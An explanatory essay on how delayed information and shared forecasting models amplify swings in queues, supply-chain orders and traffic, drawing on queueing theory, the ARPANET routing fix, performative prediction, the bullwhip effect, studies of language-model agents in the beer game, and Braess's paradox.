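When firms have different delays, each reacts to a different moment in the past, and their corrections partly cancel. *A Note on Asymptotic Stability Conditions for Delay Difference Equations*, by Kaewong, Lenbury and Niamsup, studies a version of the equation with several evenly spaced delays. If five equally responsive firms have delays of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, their average delay is 2, but the limit on their combined *g* is 0.955 instead of the 0.618 that applies when every firm has a delay of 2. The five firms with a *g* of 0.75 would now settle. A narrower spread raises the limit less. If the response is divided equally between delays of 1, 2 and 3, the limit is 0.708,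 and a *g* of 0.75 is still too strong.

The benefit depends on some firms having fresher information. If all firms have a delay of 1, the limit is 1. If half of the response then slips to a delay of 3, the limit falls to 0.764. Mitzenmacher's simulations fit this pattern. Sending jobs to the shortest posted queue worked badly when every job had information of exactly the same age. It worked much better when the age was random with the same average, because jobs arriving together no longer had the same information about the queues. Ages spread evenly from zero to twice the average helped far more than ages spread from half to one and a half times the average. Mitzenmacher attributed this to some jobs in the wider range having almost current information.

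Firms that share a model do not necessarily act at the same time, since they may run it at different hours. Firms with different models can also receive port data with the same lag if they buy it from the same supplier. Comparing data feeds and planning schedules as well as models would help firms tell whether they will react together.

Cut-offs are more closely tied to the model itself. If the ten shippers with 500 containers each use a shared model that recommends another port whenever the reported wait exceeds two days, a rise from 1.9 to 2.1 days diverts all 5,000 containers. If they instead had ten different cut-offs, spread evenly from 1.1 to 2.9 days, the same rise would divert only 500. All ten would still divert if the wait reached three days, so the total response to a long queue is unchanged. But the response to a small change near the balanced level, on which stability depends,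 is one-tenth as large.

In *Queues with Delayed Information*, Doldo and Pender (2022) worked out how the critical delay depends on this local sensitivity. In the simplest version of their model, a customer weighs the reported length of each queue by a number θ and adds a random personal preference. A large θ makes customers behave more alike because the reports outweigh their preferences. The earlier example, with ten arrivals per service and a critical delay of 0.36, has θ equal to 1. Halving θ would raise the critical delay to 0.87, and if θ were below 0.2, no delay could start a swing. Differences between firms work like these random preferences, and a shared model reduces those differences when it replaces the firms' own judgements.

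Rounding can have a similar effect, because it gives everyone the same cut-offs. Nirenberg, Daw and Pender (2018), in *The Impact of Queue Length Rounding and Delayed App Information*, recorded the waits for 50 attractions in the Walt Disney World app about once a minute for three months, and almost all were multiples of five minutes. In their simulations of two queues, reporting lengths in multiples of five produced larger oscillations than reporting whole numbers, even when the information was almost current. A longer delay made the oscillations larger still. They believed that rounding and delay also caused the swings they observed at real rides, but they had no arrival data to rule out other causes, such as a parade that emptied the queues.

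Shared mistakes also matter, even if the system is stable. Suppose each of the five firms misjudges the gap at every step by a new random amount with variance *s*², and acts on 15 percent of its mistake. Together the mistakes push the gap by an amount with variance 0.11*s*² if they are independent across firms and 0.56*s*² if they are identical. At *d* = 1, each push sets off a series of shrinking overshoots, which make the variance of the gap 3.4 times that of the pushes. The variance of the port's yard is therefore 0.38*s*² when the mistakes are independent and 1.9*s*² when the firms share them. In either case, a port manager would see the yard keep swinging.

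Separate models would lose most of this advantage if their errors were as similar as those of the time-series models Das and colleagues compared.

### How the ARPANET reduced its swings

In the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, delays, rules and data were all identical. Every node ran the same routing program with the same table of link costs. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes the problems this caused after 1979, when the cost of a link was the recent packet delay on it, averaged over ten seconds.

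Suppose two identical links, A and B, join two regions, and most of the traffic is using A. The reported delay on A rises, and all the nodes receive the new figure at nearly the same moment. They all move their traffic to B. The next measurement finds A empty and B congested, so they all move back. Half of the capacity between the regions is idle at any time, and sending out the constantly changing figures wastes more of the network's capacity. This did not happen in light traffic, when a link's delay depended mainly on its length and speed and hardly at all on how many packets used it.

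The response was too strong partly because link costs could vary so widely. A busy link could have a reported cost 20 times that of an idle link of the same speed. Khanna and Zinky calculated that an average link lost all its traffic once its reported cost equaled that of about four ordinary links, which could happen when it was only 75 percent busy.

In July 1987 engineers changed how the network calculated costs. They capped the cost of a busy link at about three times that of an idle one, averaged each new measurement with older ones, and limited the change in reported cost at each update to a little more than half an ordinary link's cost. A link that came back into service started at its highest cost, so that traffic returned to it gradually. The nodes still made their routing decisions simultaneously, because staggering them would have required extensive changes to how the network forwarded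 packets.

Between May and August 1987, the average round trip at peak hours fell by 46 percent, from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic rose by 13 percent. Part of the improvement came from a change in the traffic, since the shortest available paths were 18 percent shorter in August. But packet losses from congestion also dropped sharply just after the routing change, and Khanna and Zinky attributed most of the gain to steadier routing. Small oscillations could remain, but the limit on each adjustment kept them from emptying a link.

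After the repair, the nodes still used the same rule and the same data at the same moment, but the network became steadier because each update moved less traffic. A company whose routing model serves many shippers could do something similar by limiting how much its recommendations change from one hour to the next, though the shippers might not welcome it. Khanna and Zinky wrote that under heavy load the goal should be a good path for the average route instead of the best path for every route. ARPANET nodes could not opt out of this, but a shipper can switch to a competitor whose software still recommends the fastest port.

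Telling customers how a queue is changing can also reduce oscillations. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) analyses customers who learn each queue's earlier length and how quickly it is growing or shrinking. With the right weight on this extra information, the oscillations become smaller. The weight also affects how long the delay must be before they begin.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction to them

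The rate at which a queue is changing gives a crude prediction of its length when the customer arrives. A forecaster could go further and predict what will happen after everyone has reacted to the forecast. If the forecaster ignores that reaction, it may make the forecast wrong. Suppose 5,000 containers would head for the second port if nobody expected congestion there, and shippers send 200 elsewhere for every 300 in a public forecast. A forecast of 5,000 would divert 3,333, and only 1,667 would arrive. A forecast of zero would bring all 5,000. A forecast of 3,000 would divert 2,000, so the predicted 3,000 would arrive.

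Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a self-consistent forecast, one that remains correct after people react to it, exists under fairly general conditions. The outcome must stay within fixed bounds and change continuously as the forecast changes. Then, if the lowest possible forecast is too low and the highest is too high, some forecast in between must be right. The proof shows that public predictions about people are not bound to fail, but it doesn't help forecasters learn how people will react.

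A shared cut-off can make the shippers' combined response discontinuous. Suppose all ten shippers use one model that recommends the second port when the forecast is 3,000 containers or fewer and another port when it is higher. Any forecast up to 3,000 brings 5,000 containers, and any higher forecast brings none, so no single forecast can be right. If the cut-offs differ between shippers, the response is more gradual and some forecast will be close to right. The forecaster could also give different shippers different forecasts.

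Even if a self-consistent forecast exists, a forecaster may not reach it by trial and error. Suppose the forecaster starts at 5,000 and each day publishes the previous day's arrivals as the new forecast. The forecasts run 5,000, 1,667, 3,889, 2,407 and 3,395, approaching 3,000. If every 300 containers in the forecast deter 400 instead of 200, the self-consistent forecast is 2,143. A forecaster who starts nearby at 2,000 then publishes 2,333, 1,889, 2,481 and 1,691, moving further from 2,143 each day. In the earlier equation, *g* is 1.67 in the first case and 2.33 in the second, and the limit without delay is 2.

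Machine-learning researchers call predictions that change what they predict "performative". In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own use has affected. They called a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that result from using it. Their theorem gives the exact limit on how much the data can shift when the model changes if retraining is to lead to a stable model. For the port forecast with squared error, each extra container in the forecast must deter less than one container. A stable model can still be less accurate than another whose use would have made the data more predictable. A self-consistent forecast can also be bad for shippers, since it might correctly predict a long queue.

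Learning from experience can also fail when people respond to a forecast of one another's behaviour. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that a warning about others switching to the quieter of two roads kept nearly all of one group of AI agents on the crowded one, round after round, so the warning stayed false.

Rival forecasters make the problem harder. Suppose two companies each advise five of the ten shippers, and the reaction is the milder one, in which every 300 containers in either company's forecast deter 100. If both companies forecast 3,000 containers, both are right. But if each accounts for its own customers' reaction and ignores that of its rival's customers, its self-consistent forecast is 3,750. Together the two forecasts deter 2,500 containers, and only 2,500 arrive. Both companies overestimate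 the queue by 1,250 containers, even though they use separate models and each allows for the effect of its own forecast.

To get this right, a company would have to know how much cargo its rival's customers control, how strongly they react and what the rival is about to publish, which depends on what the rival expects the company to do. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues extended the theory to this case in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2023) and found that companies that repeatedly retrain their models can reach a joint stable point without working all this out, but again only if the data do not change too much in response to the models.

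Small forecasting companies may have little reason to account for how shippers react to their forecasts. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures how far a firm's choice of algorithm can change people's behaviour, and shows that a firm with little such power can do no better than to optimise for the data as they are. If 20 companies each advise one shipper in 20, each can reasonably ignore its own effect, but every forecast then omits the shippers' combined reaction. A single company that advised all the shippers would have an effect too large to miss, and would not have to guess rivals' forecasts. It would still need to record what its customers did after each forecast, including those who ignored it, because it could not learn their reaction from the forecasts alone.

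## Supply-chain orders placed from a shared forecast

Sales forecasts affect how much firms order, and their suppliers often see only those orders, which can be a misleading guide to demand. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, described how distributors' orders for Procter & Gamble's diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain. Resellers' orders for Hewlett-Packard printers swung much more than customers' purchases, and orders to the company's chip division swung even more. This is the bullwhip effect, which tends to grow with each step up the supply chain. The bullwhip ratio measures it for one firm by dividing the variance of the firm's orders by the variance of the demand it faces.

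### How a small forecast revision becomes a large order

Under the order-up-to rule, a common way to restock, a firm orders enough each week to bring its stock, including goods already on their way, up to a target. If the target never changes, the firm reorders what it sold, and its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. But the target has to cover expected sales until a new order arrives, so if delivery takes *L* weeks, the target is *L* times the weekly forecast, plus some safety stock. When the forecast rises by one unit, the target rises by *L* units, and the firm orders all of them at once on top of replacing what it sold.

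Suppose a retailer usually sells 100 units a week, waits four weeks for delivery, and forecasts by averaging the last eight weeks. One week it sells 140. The average rises by 5 and its target for four weeks of stock rises by 20, so the retailer orders 160. Sales then return to 100, and so do the orders. Eight weeks later the 140 drops out of the average, the target falls by 20, and the retailer orders 80. A one-time rise of 40 units in sales has led to one order 60 above normal and a later one 20 below.

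Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, worked out how much variance this adds. If each week's sales are independent of the others and the retailer averages the last *p* weeks, its bullwhip ratio is at least

1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

The retailer's order equals (1 + *L*/*p*) times last week's sales, minus *L*/*p* times the sales of the week that has just left the average. Sales in the two weeks are independent, so the variance of the order is the variance of sales times the sum of the squares of the two multipliers. For *L* = 4 and *p* = 8, that sum is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. The bound is exact when the target includes no safety stock, and Chen and colleagues found in simulations that it is close otherwise. Only the ratio of *L* to *p* matters, so halving the delivery time or doubling the number of weeks in the average would lower the sum from 2.5 to 1.625.

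The retailer in this example is reacting to noise. Its average sales never change, so the best forecast would never change either, and a good enough model could remove the whole effect. Lee and colleagues showed that the effect remains when high sales in one week make high sales likely in the next. Their retailer had a correct model of its demand and minimised its own costs, but its orders still varied more than its sales, and the gap grew with the delivery time. If the correlation between one week's sales and the next is 0.5 and the target has to cover four weeks, their formula gives a bullwhip ratio of about 2.8.

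Lee and colleagues found four causes of the bullwhip effect by showing that orders would match sales if all four were absent. Firms that forecast from past sales amplify changes in demand, as described above. When supply runs short, firms inflate their orders to compete for it. When each order has a fixed cost, they combine several days' needs into one order. When prices change, they stock up while goods are cheap and then buy nothing for a while.

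Ordering in batches makes a supplier's daily orders vary more when firms order at the same time. Suppose 100 retailers each sell an average of 20 units on each of five working days, with a daily standard deviation of 9, and each orders once a week. If 20 of them order each day, the standard deviation of the supplier's daily total is 4.5 percent of its mean. This rises to about 20 percent if each retailer's order day is random, and to 200 percent if all 100 order on Monday. Lee and colleagues reported that simultaneous ordering was common because many assembly plants ran monthly planning software and sent their orders at almost the same time. Some manufacturers received more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week. A company whose AI model replans for every customer on Monday morning could cause the same crowding even if every customer's forecast were different.

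### A hundred buyers and one supplier

Most of a single retailer's amplification averages out at a supplier with many independent customers. Suppose 100 retailers each sell 100 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and each has a bullwhip ratio of 2.5. One retailer's orders then have a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 32, or 32 percent of the mean. If the retailers' sales are independent, the supplier's total orders have a mean of 10,000 and a variance of 100,000. Their standard deviation is 316, or 3.2 percent of the mean.

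Now suppose all 100 retailers use a shared model that revises every retailer's forecast in the same direction each week, perhaps because it takes in a new economic indicator. If this common revision has a standard deviation of 2.5 units of weekly sales, the four-week delivery time turns it into 10 units on each order. Each retailer's order variance rises only from 1,000 to 1,100, which a retailer would hardly notice. But the supplier's total gains a common part with a standard deviation of 1,000. The total's standard deviation rises to 1,049, or 10.5 percent of the mean, and its variance becomes 11 times as large. Adding more retailers would do little to lower that percentage, because averaging across retailers does not reduce the common part.

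These figures overstate how much a shared forecast adds to the supplier's swing if the retailers' separate models would have responded to the same news. The table shows how that swing changes with the correlation between the retailers' revisions when every retailer's revision is the same size.

| Correlation between retailers' forecast revisions | Standard deviation of the supplier's total, as a share of the mean |
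|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 8.4% |
| 0.9 | 10.0% |
| 1 (every revision identical) | 10.5% |

Most of the harm to the supplier occurs even when the correlation between retailers' forecast revisions is low. If the revisions of time-series foundation models are as similar as the errors that Das and colleagues measured, having each retailer use a different model would barely reduce that harm.

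The effect of a shared model also depends on the number of customers. A supplier with only five of these retailers gets little smoothing from combining their orders, so its swing is 14.1 percent when the orders are independent and 17.3 percent when they share the common revision. The retailers' sales may also rise and fall together, as in a recession. If a quarter of the variance of each retailer's sales is common to all 100, the supplier's swing is already 16.0 percent without a shared model, and the common revision raises it to 18.9 percent.

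### What company data show

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) used industry-level US data to test whether industries amplify the variance of their demand. Wholesale industries did, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. If every firm amplified, suppliers several steps from the consumer would face enormous swings, but manufacturers' demand was not much more volatile than retailers'. Highly seasonal industries tended to smooth demand, probably because a firm that expects a busy December can build up stock in advance.

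Data on single firms show more amplification. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. Orders varied more than sales at about two-thirds of them. The mean excess was 15.8 percent of the variance of demand, and the median was 6.7 percent. The standard deviation across firms was nearly three times the mean, so a famous case such as diapers is a poor guide to a typical company. The average effect fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008.

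One reason for the gap between the two studies is that industry totals add together firms whose swings partly cancel. Yao, Duan and Huo, in *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects*, found the same effect within a large Chinese supermarket chain, using over 700,000 observations of 487 products. The bullwhip ratio was lower when they pooled the stores' orders for a product than when they measured each store separately. The chain's supply chain manager told them, "we have never worried about it". The stores' orders offset one another despite common ownership, presumably because each store responded partly to its own customers. Orders from firms that run one shared model on different sales histories could also partly offset one another.

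Osadchiy, Schmidt and Wu (2021), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Networks*, tested directly whether amplification travels from customer to supplier. They sorted firms into layers by their distance from the consumer. According to Osadchiy's summary of the work in Future Factory's *Mitigating the Bullwhip effect in supply networks*, firms' orders were on average 19 percent more variable than their demand. Variability stayed at about 21 percent from layer to layer, whereas a 19 percent increase compounded over four layers would have roughly doubled it.

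Osadchiy and colleagues traced part of this stability to suppliers' choice of customers. Suppliers' demand became smoother both when they added a customer and when they dropped one, so averaging over more customers doesn't fully explain the effect. Suppliers particularly valued customers who ordered in the slow season. The researchers concluded that a customer with erratic orders can be very valuable if it doesn't order at the same time as the others.

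A shared forecast would weaken the protection a supplier gets from serving varied customers, to the extent that it changed when those customers order. A competent model would still predict that garden centres and ski shops peak in different months, so a supplier to both would keep the benefit of serving them. The protection would weaken when a forecast revision reached both kinds of shop at once, for example because the model had become more pessimistic about household spending. If a supplier had chosen its customers for their past ordering patterns, those patterns would also become a poor guide after several of the customers adopted the same model. In its summary of a 2011 paper by Osadchiy, Gaur and Seshadri, strategy+business called the part of demand variation that suppliers cannot diversify away systematic risk. A common revision would add to this risk even if consumers' purchases had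 not changed.

None of these studies compared firms by the forecasting model they used, so the loss of protection remains an arithmetic prediction. Bray and Mendelson's data end well before firms could buy forecasts from foundation models.

### Phantom orders

A shortage gives firms a reason to order more than they need. Suppose each of the 100 retailers wants 100 units, but the supplier has only 8,000 and divides them in proportion to orders. If every retailer orders 100, each gets 80. A retailer that orders 125 while the others order 100 gets almost exactly the 100 it wants. If they all order 125, each gets 80 again, and the supplier sees demand for 12,500 units when customers want 10,000. The extra 2,500 are phantom orders, which will disappear as soon as the shortage ends.

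Lee and colleagues proved that, when a supplier rations in this way, retailers who each minimise their own costs order more than they would with unlimited supply. They also described how a retailer whose sales jump expects that other retailers have seen a similar jump, so it fears a shortage and orders even more. A retailer has to guess what the others have seen when they forecast separately, but it can be fairly sure if it knows that they use the same model. A 2018 study of a supermarket chain, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that such rationing games do cause a bullwhip effect.

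The shortage need not be real. Suppose the supplier can make 11,000 units, more than the 10,000 that the 100 retailers need, but a shared model forecasts a shortage and recommends that each retailer order 120 units instead of 100. If all of them do, orders reach 12,000 and the supplier can fill only about 92 percent of them, so the forecast looks correct to each retailer. Each also receives 110 units, ten more than it can sell, and will cut its orders later. The forecast seems to come true only if more than 50 retailers follow it, because otherwise the supplier can fill every order. In the port example, by contrast, a forecast of congestion tended to make itself false because shippers went elsewhere.

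During the shortages of 2020 to 2022, some buyers ordered far ahead of their needs or placed duplicate orders with several suppliers. Part of the rush was justified, because demand for chips and household goods had risen and factories and ports had fallen behind. When sales slowed in 2022, the goods kept arriving, and that June the US retailer Target announced that it would cancel orders and cut prices to clear excess stock. Nobody knows how much of the demand was phantom, because an inflated order looks the same as a genuine one to the supplier that receives it. The buyers did not need a shared model to act alike, since they were all reading about the same shortage, but a shared model might make such a rush faster and more uniform.

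A supplier can remove much of the incentive to inflate orders by rationing scarce products according to past sales instead of current orders. Lee and colleagues reported that General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard did this. Under this rule, a firm would gain nothing by following a model that recommended an inflated order.

### Better forecasts and shorter delays

The best argument for shared models is that they could shrink the bullwhip effect at every firm. Bray and Mendelson's theory implies that a firm amplifies swings in demand less when it learns about demand earlier or receives deliveries faster. Consistent with this, the average effect fell after 1994, as retailers and manufacturers were beginning to exchange sales data electronically, although the data do not isolate the cause. A cheap shared model could bring such gains to small firms that could not have built a good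 forecasting system themselves.

Suppose, using the numbers from the earlier example, that the shared model removes the retailers' amplification entirely, lowering their bullwhip ratio from 2.5 to 1. For the supplier with 100 customers, the total swing then falls only if the common part of each order has a standard deviation below about 2.4 units, which corresponds to common forecast revisions of about 0.6 percent of weekly sales. Revisions four times as large, as in the example, would raise its swing from 3.2 to 10.2 percent. For the supplier with five customers, the same revisions would lower the swing from 14.1 to 13.4 percent, because the benefit of steadier orders from each customer outweighs the effect of those orders moving together. Under these assumptions, a shared model helps suppliers with a few large customers and hurts those that serve many small ones.

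Evidence from firms that have adopted AI is thin. Weisz, Herold and Kummer noted in *Revisiting the bullwhip effect* that little research had examined whether AI reduces the bullwhip effect. A 2025 working paper by Miao, Tang and colleagues comes closest. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI*, the researchers studied 239 listed US manufacturers and 796 of their suppliers, measuring AI use through job advertisements for AI skills. Manufacturers that advertised more such jobs ran more efficiently, and so did their suppliers, even those that had not adopted AI. The link was stronger in complex supply chains and after two years.

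The researchers attributed the suppliers' gains to steadier production plans at their customers, which would be the opposite of a bullwhip. But they measured the suppliers' inventory turnover, not the variance of the orders they received. Job advertisements are also a poor guide to whether firms use the same model. A manufacturer that hires machine-learning engineers may well be building its own forecasting system, while a firm that buys forecasts from a large provider may not need to hire any. The study is therefore better evidence that AI forecasting helps suppliers than that they benefit when firms use the same AI.

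### How people play the beer game

Even a perfect forecast would not prevent every bullwhip effect, because firms can mishandle the orders themselves. The standard experiment is the beer game, in which four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, each player orders from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, goods take about two weeks to ship, and players pay for both unsold stock and unfilled orders. In the usual version, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that, and this single increase is enough to cause large swings at the factory.

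In John Sterman's 1989 ordering experiment, players did not fully count their supply line, the goods they had ordered but not yet received. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) gives his estimates for the average player, who closed 26 percent of a gap in stock each week but counted only 34 percent of the supply line. The shippers who kept diverting containers from the port made the same mistake. When Joo and colleagues simulated a supply chain using Sterman's estimates and customer demand with no trend, the ratio of order variance to demand variance rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory. Under an order-up-to rule with fixed targets, the ratio stayed between 1.06 and 1.19.

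Lee and colleagues agreed that players of the game neglect the supply line, but they also proposed another explanation. Players do not know what customers will demand, so they may sensibly treat a jump in orders as a sign of future demand. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue separated the two explanations in 2006 by telling every player the distribution of customer demand. They also kept prices constant and removed any need to batch or ration. The bullwhip effect remained, and they traced part of it to players neglecting the supply line. The players already knew the demand distribution, so a better forecast would not have helped them.

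### Language models in the beer game

Large language models can now play the game in place of people. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model run all four companies for 25 weeks, repeated each setup 30 times, and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Earlier models had about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, had costs 33 percent lower than the students' with no special help, and the small open model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77 percent lower. With a spending cap and shared data on customer demand, the best setup saved up to 80 percent.

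Costs varied widely between games. With GPT-5 mini, the average cost was 3,927 and the worst was 8,644, although every game had the same customers and instructions. Orders differed most from game to game at the factory end of the chain, and the differences grew from week to week. They appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so demand could not have caused them. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 10 or 100 times for each decision and taking the most common answer did not reduce it. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a stable way of managing stock and, like people, overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected the supply line.

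Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped it from ordering huge amounts after running out of stock. Average costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, they fell by 3 percent in one comparison and 22 percent in another, where the cap also cut the worst cost by 45 percent. Such a cap prevents panic ordering at one firm, but it would not stop 100 retailers from each ordering 10 percent more in the same week.

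Long and colleagues got better results by training one copy of Qwen-3 4B on the experience of all four companies in the game, which cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the worst from 2,847 to 1,353. When each company instead trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Sharing a model made orders steadier in this case, but the companies were each other's customers and suppliers, and they gained when their decisions fitted together. Retailers that buy from the same supplier are in a different position, because the supplier needs their orders to differ.

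Unstable ordering that harms one supply chain might help a supplier that serves many. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) ran three small models in a 12-period supply-chain game. They often ordered nothing for a period or more and then placed a large order, although the game gave them no reason to batch orders. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions. When Amar replayed a game with GPT-6 Luna and the same customer demand, the supplier's bullwhip ratio changed from 8.0 to 134.2. If 100 retailers used this model, their large orders might fall in different weeks and partly cancel out. With a more consistent model, those orders could fall in the same weeks. Amar used only three demand patterns, and the differences between reruns were as large as the effects under study, so the size of the ratios means little.

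Unlike random differences of this kind, a shared tendency does not cancel out. Joo and colleagues looked for such a tendency in how models respond to a warning. In their simulated chain, an overseas factory ships through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent. On day 17, the port either closes for three days or stays open. The stated probabilities match how often the port closes. Four recent models each ran the whole chain under ten patterns of customer demand.

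An importer that follows an order-up-to rule gains slightly by stocking up a little. The best of the simple rules, which covers half of the expected shortage, saved 7.8 cost units per run on these ten patterns, compared with ignoring the warning. Every one of the AI-run chains cost more with the warning than without it:

| Model running the chain | Extra units ordered, days 11 to 15, when the update raised the risk | Average change in cost from having the warning |
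|---|---|---|
| Rule covering the full expected shortage | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

The increases for the two Claude models were statistically significant, and those for the two GPT models were not. False alarms caused 44 to 90 percent of the losses, but no chain gained on average even when the port did close. In three of the four chains, the retailer and wholesaler stocked up substantially although the port did not supply them directly, which drew goods away from the importer just before it needed them. In Sonnet's chain, this tripled the importer's unfilled orders when the port closed. Joo and colleagues compared this to the shortage game of Lee and colleagues, except that here a forecast alone set off the stockpiling, before anything was scarce. Sonnet also counted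 the smallest share of its supply line. The other three models counted 47 to 90 percent of theirs, more than Sterman's players did.

These experiments do not test the argument about shared models, because each simulated a single supply chain with one company in each role, so no rival firms ordered from the same supplier. Joo and colleagues' figures do allow a rough guess about rivals. After the update that raised the risk, Terra's importer had ordered 4.0 extra units over the five days, Sol's 9.2, Sonnet's 10.6 and Opus's 15.5, on top of normal orders of about 20. If many importers faced the same warning and split evenly between the four models, they would order an average of 9.8 extra units each, compared with 15.5 if they all used Opus and 4.0 if they all used Terra. A mix of models would therefore produce a smaller surge than Opus alone but would not prevent one, because all four models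 ordered more at the same time. The guess also assumes that the importers would not affect one another. In the simulation, importers never had to compete for factory capacity, which was unlimited, or for space at the port, which carried no one else's cargo.

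## What navigation apps do to traffic

Drivers compete for the same space every day, unlike the importers in the typhoon simulations, and many drivers get their routes from a few navigation apps. Roads are therefore a good place to look for the crowding that the port example predicts.

### Why the fastest route for each driver can slow everyone down

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour drive from a suburb to a city centre. The ring road takes 30 minutes however many cars use it. A shorter road takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 50 cars an hour. At 500 cars an hour, the short road takes 20 minutes, so anyone on the ring road would save time by switching. Drivers keep switching until all 1,000 are on the short road, which then also takes 30 minutes. This is the user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching alone.

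The average trip would be shortest if 500 cars took the short road and 500 took the ring road. The trip would then take 20 minutes on the short road and 30 on the ring road, an average of 25. This is the system optimum, the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time. It doesn't last if drivers choose freely, because each driver on the ring road could save about ten minutes by switching to the short road.

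The two patterns differ because drivers count their own time and ignore the delay they cause others. When 500 cars are on the short road, one more adds a fiftieth of a minute to each of the 500 trips. The total delay is ten minutes, which cancels the time the extra driver saves. An app could reach the system optimum by adding this kind of delay to each road's travel time before comparing roads, which engineers call marginal-cost routing. According to the University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, the main difficulty is predicting how one driver's choice affects congestion for the others.

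In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time at the user equilibrium is at most a third higher than at the system optimum. In the example it is a fifth higher. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled real cities, including Lisbon, Porto and those of the San Francisco Bay Area. The Register (2016) reported that they found congestion could fall by up to 30 percent if some drivers accepted slightly slower routes.

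Apps that recommend the fastest route push traffic towards the user equilibrium. Whether that helps depends on how traffic was distributed before. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 drivers know the short road without an app, and an app then spreads evenly among the drivers.

| Adoption share | Cars on the short road | Time on the short road | Average time, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 16 min | 25.8 min |
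| 29% | 500 | 20 min | 25.0 min |
| 57% | 700 | 24 min | 25.8 min |
| 100% | 1,000 | 30 min | 30.0 min |

The first users reduce the average travel time because too few cars were using the short road. Later users increase it, although each of them still saves time by following the app. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues, 2024) also found, in a more detailed simulation, that traffic did best at partial adoption, when 30 to 60 percent of drivers changed routes as the app advised.

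### When drivers lose by knowing more roads

A new road can slow everyone down even if it takes no time to drive. Suppose two routes lead to the centre, each with a narrow street and a highway. The narrow streets take one minute for every 50 cars an hour, and the highways always take 25 minutes. The narrow street comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. If 500 cars an hour take each route, every trip takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

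Now the city opens a very fast link from the end of the northern street to the start of the southern one, so drivers can use both streets and avoid both highways. Even with all 1,000 cars on it, a narrow street takes 20 minutes, less than a highway takes. Everyone therefore uses both streets, and every trip takes 40 minutes. A driver who went back to a highway would need 45. Closing the link would save everyone five minutes. This is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

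An app that tells every driver about an existing but little-known link has the same effect as building it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, studied what happens when only some drivers learn of a new road, and found that those drivers can lose by it. In one of their examples, two roads lead into a town, two lead out, and a bypass avoids it. Counting their unit of traffic as 1,000 cars and their unit of travel cost as ten minutes, the roads are:

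- a good road in, which takes 5 minutes per 1,000 cars;
- a poor road in, which takes 7.5 minutes plus 10 per 1,000 cars;
- a narrow road out, which takes 13.3 minutes per 1,000 cars;
- a wide road out, which always takes 20 minutes;
- the bypass, which takes 10 minutes per 1,000 cars.

One group of 3,250 drivers knows the poor road in, the narrow road out and the bypass. Another group of 1,000 knows the good road in, the wide road out and the bypass. At equilibrium, 750 drivers from the large group and all 1,000 from the small group go through the town, and the other 2,500 take the bypass. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

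An app then tells drivers in the large group about the good road into the town. They stop using the poor road, and more of them now go through the town. The good road slows down, so the small group switches to the bypass. In the new equilibrium, 1,500 drivers from the large group go through the town, and the other 1,750 take the bypass along with all 1,000 from the small group. Every trip takes 27.5 minutes, including those of the drivers the app informed.

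Acemoglu and colleagues proved which road networks are safe from the informational paradox whatever their travel times. The network must be a chain of sections, and within each section every route must include at least one road that no other route uses. The town alone would qualify, with its roads in as one section and its roads out as the next, but the town with its bypass does not, because the bypass runs past both sections. Braess's original paradox cannot occur there, so the informational version can occur in more networks. Few real networks meet the conditions. Those that don't would produce the paradox under some combination of travel times and traffic, but the proof doesn't show how often cities have such a combination. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the worst possible loss is no greater than when all drivers know all the roads.

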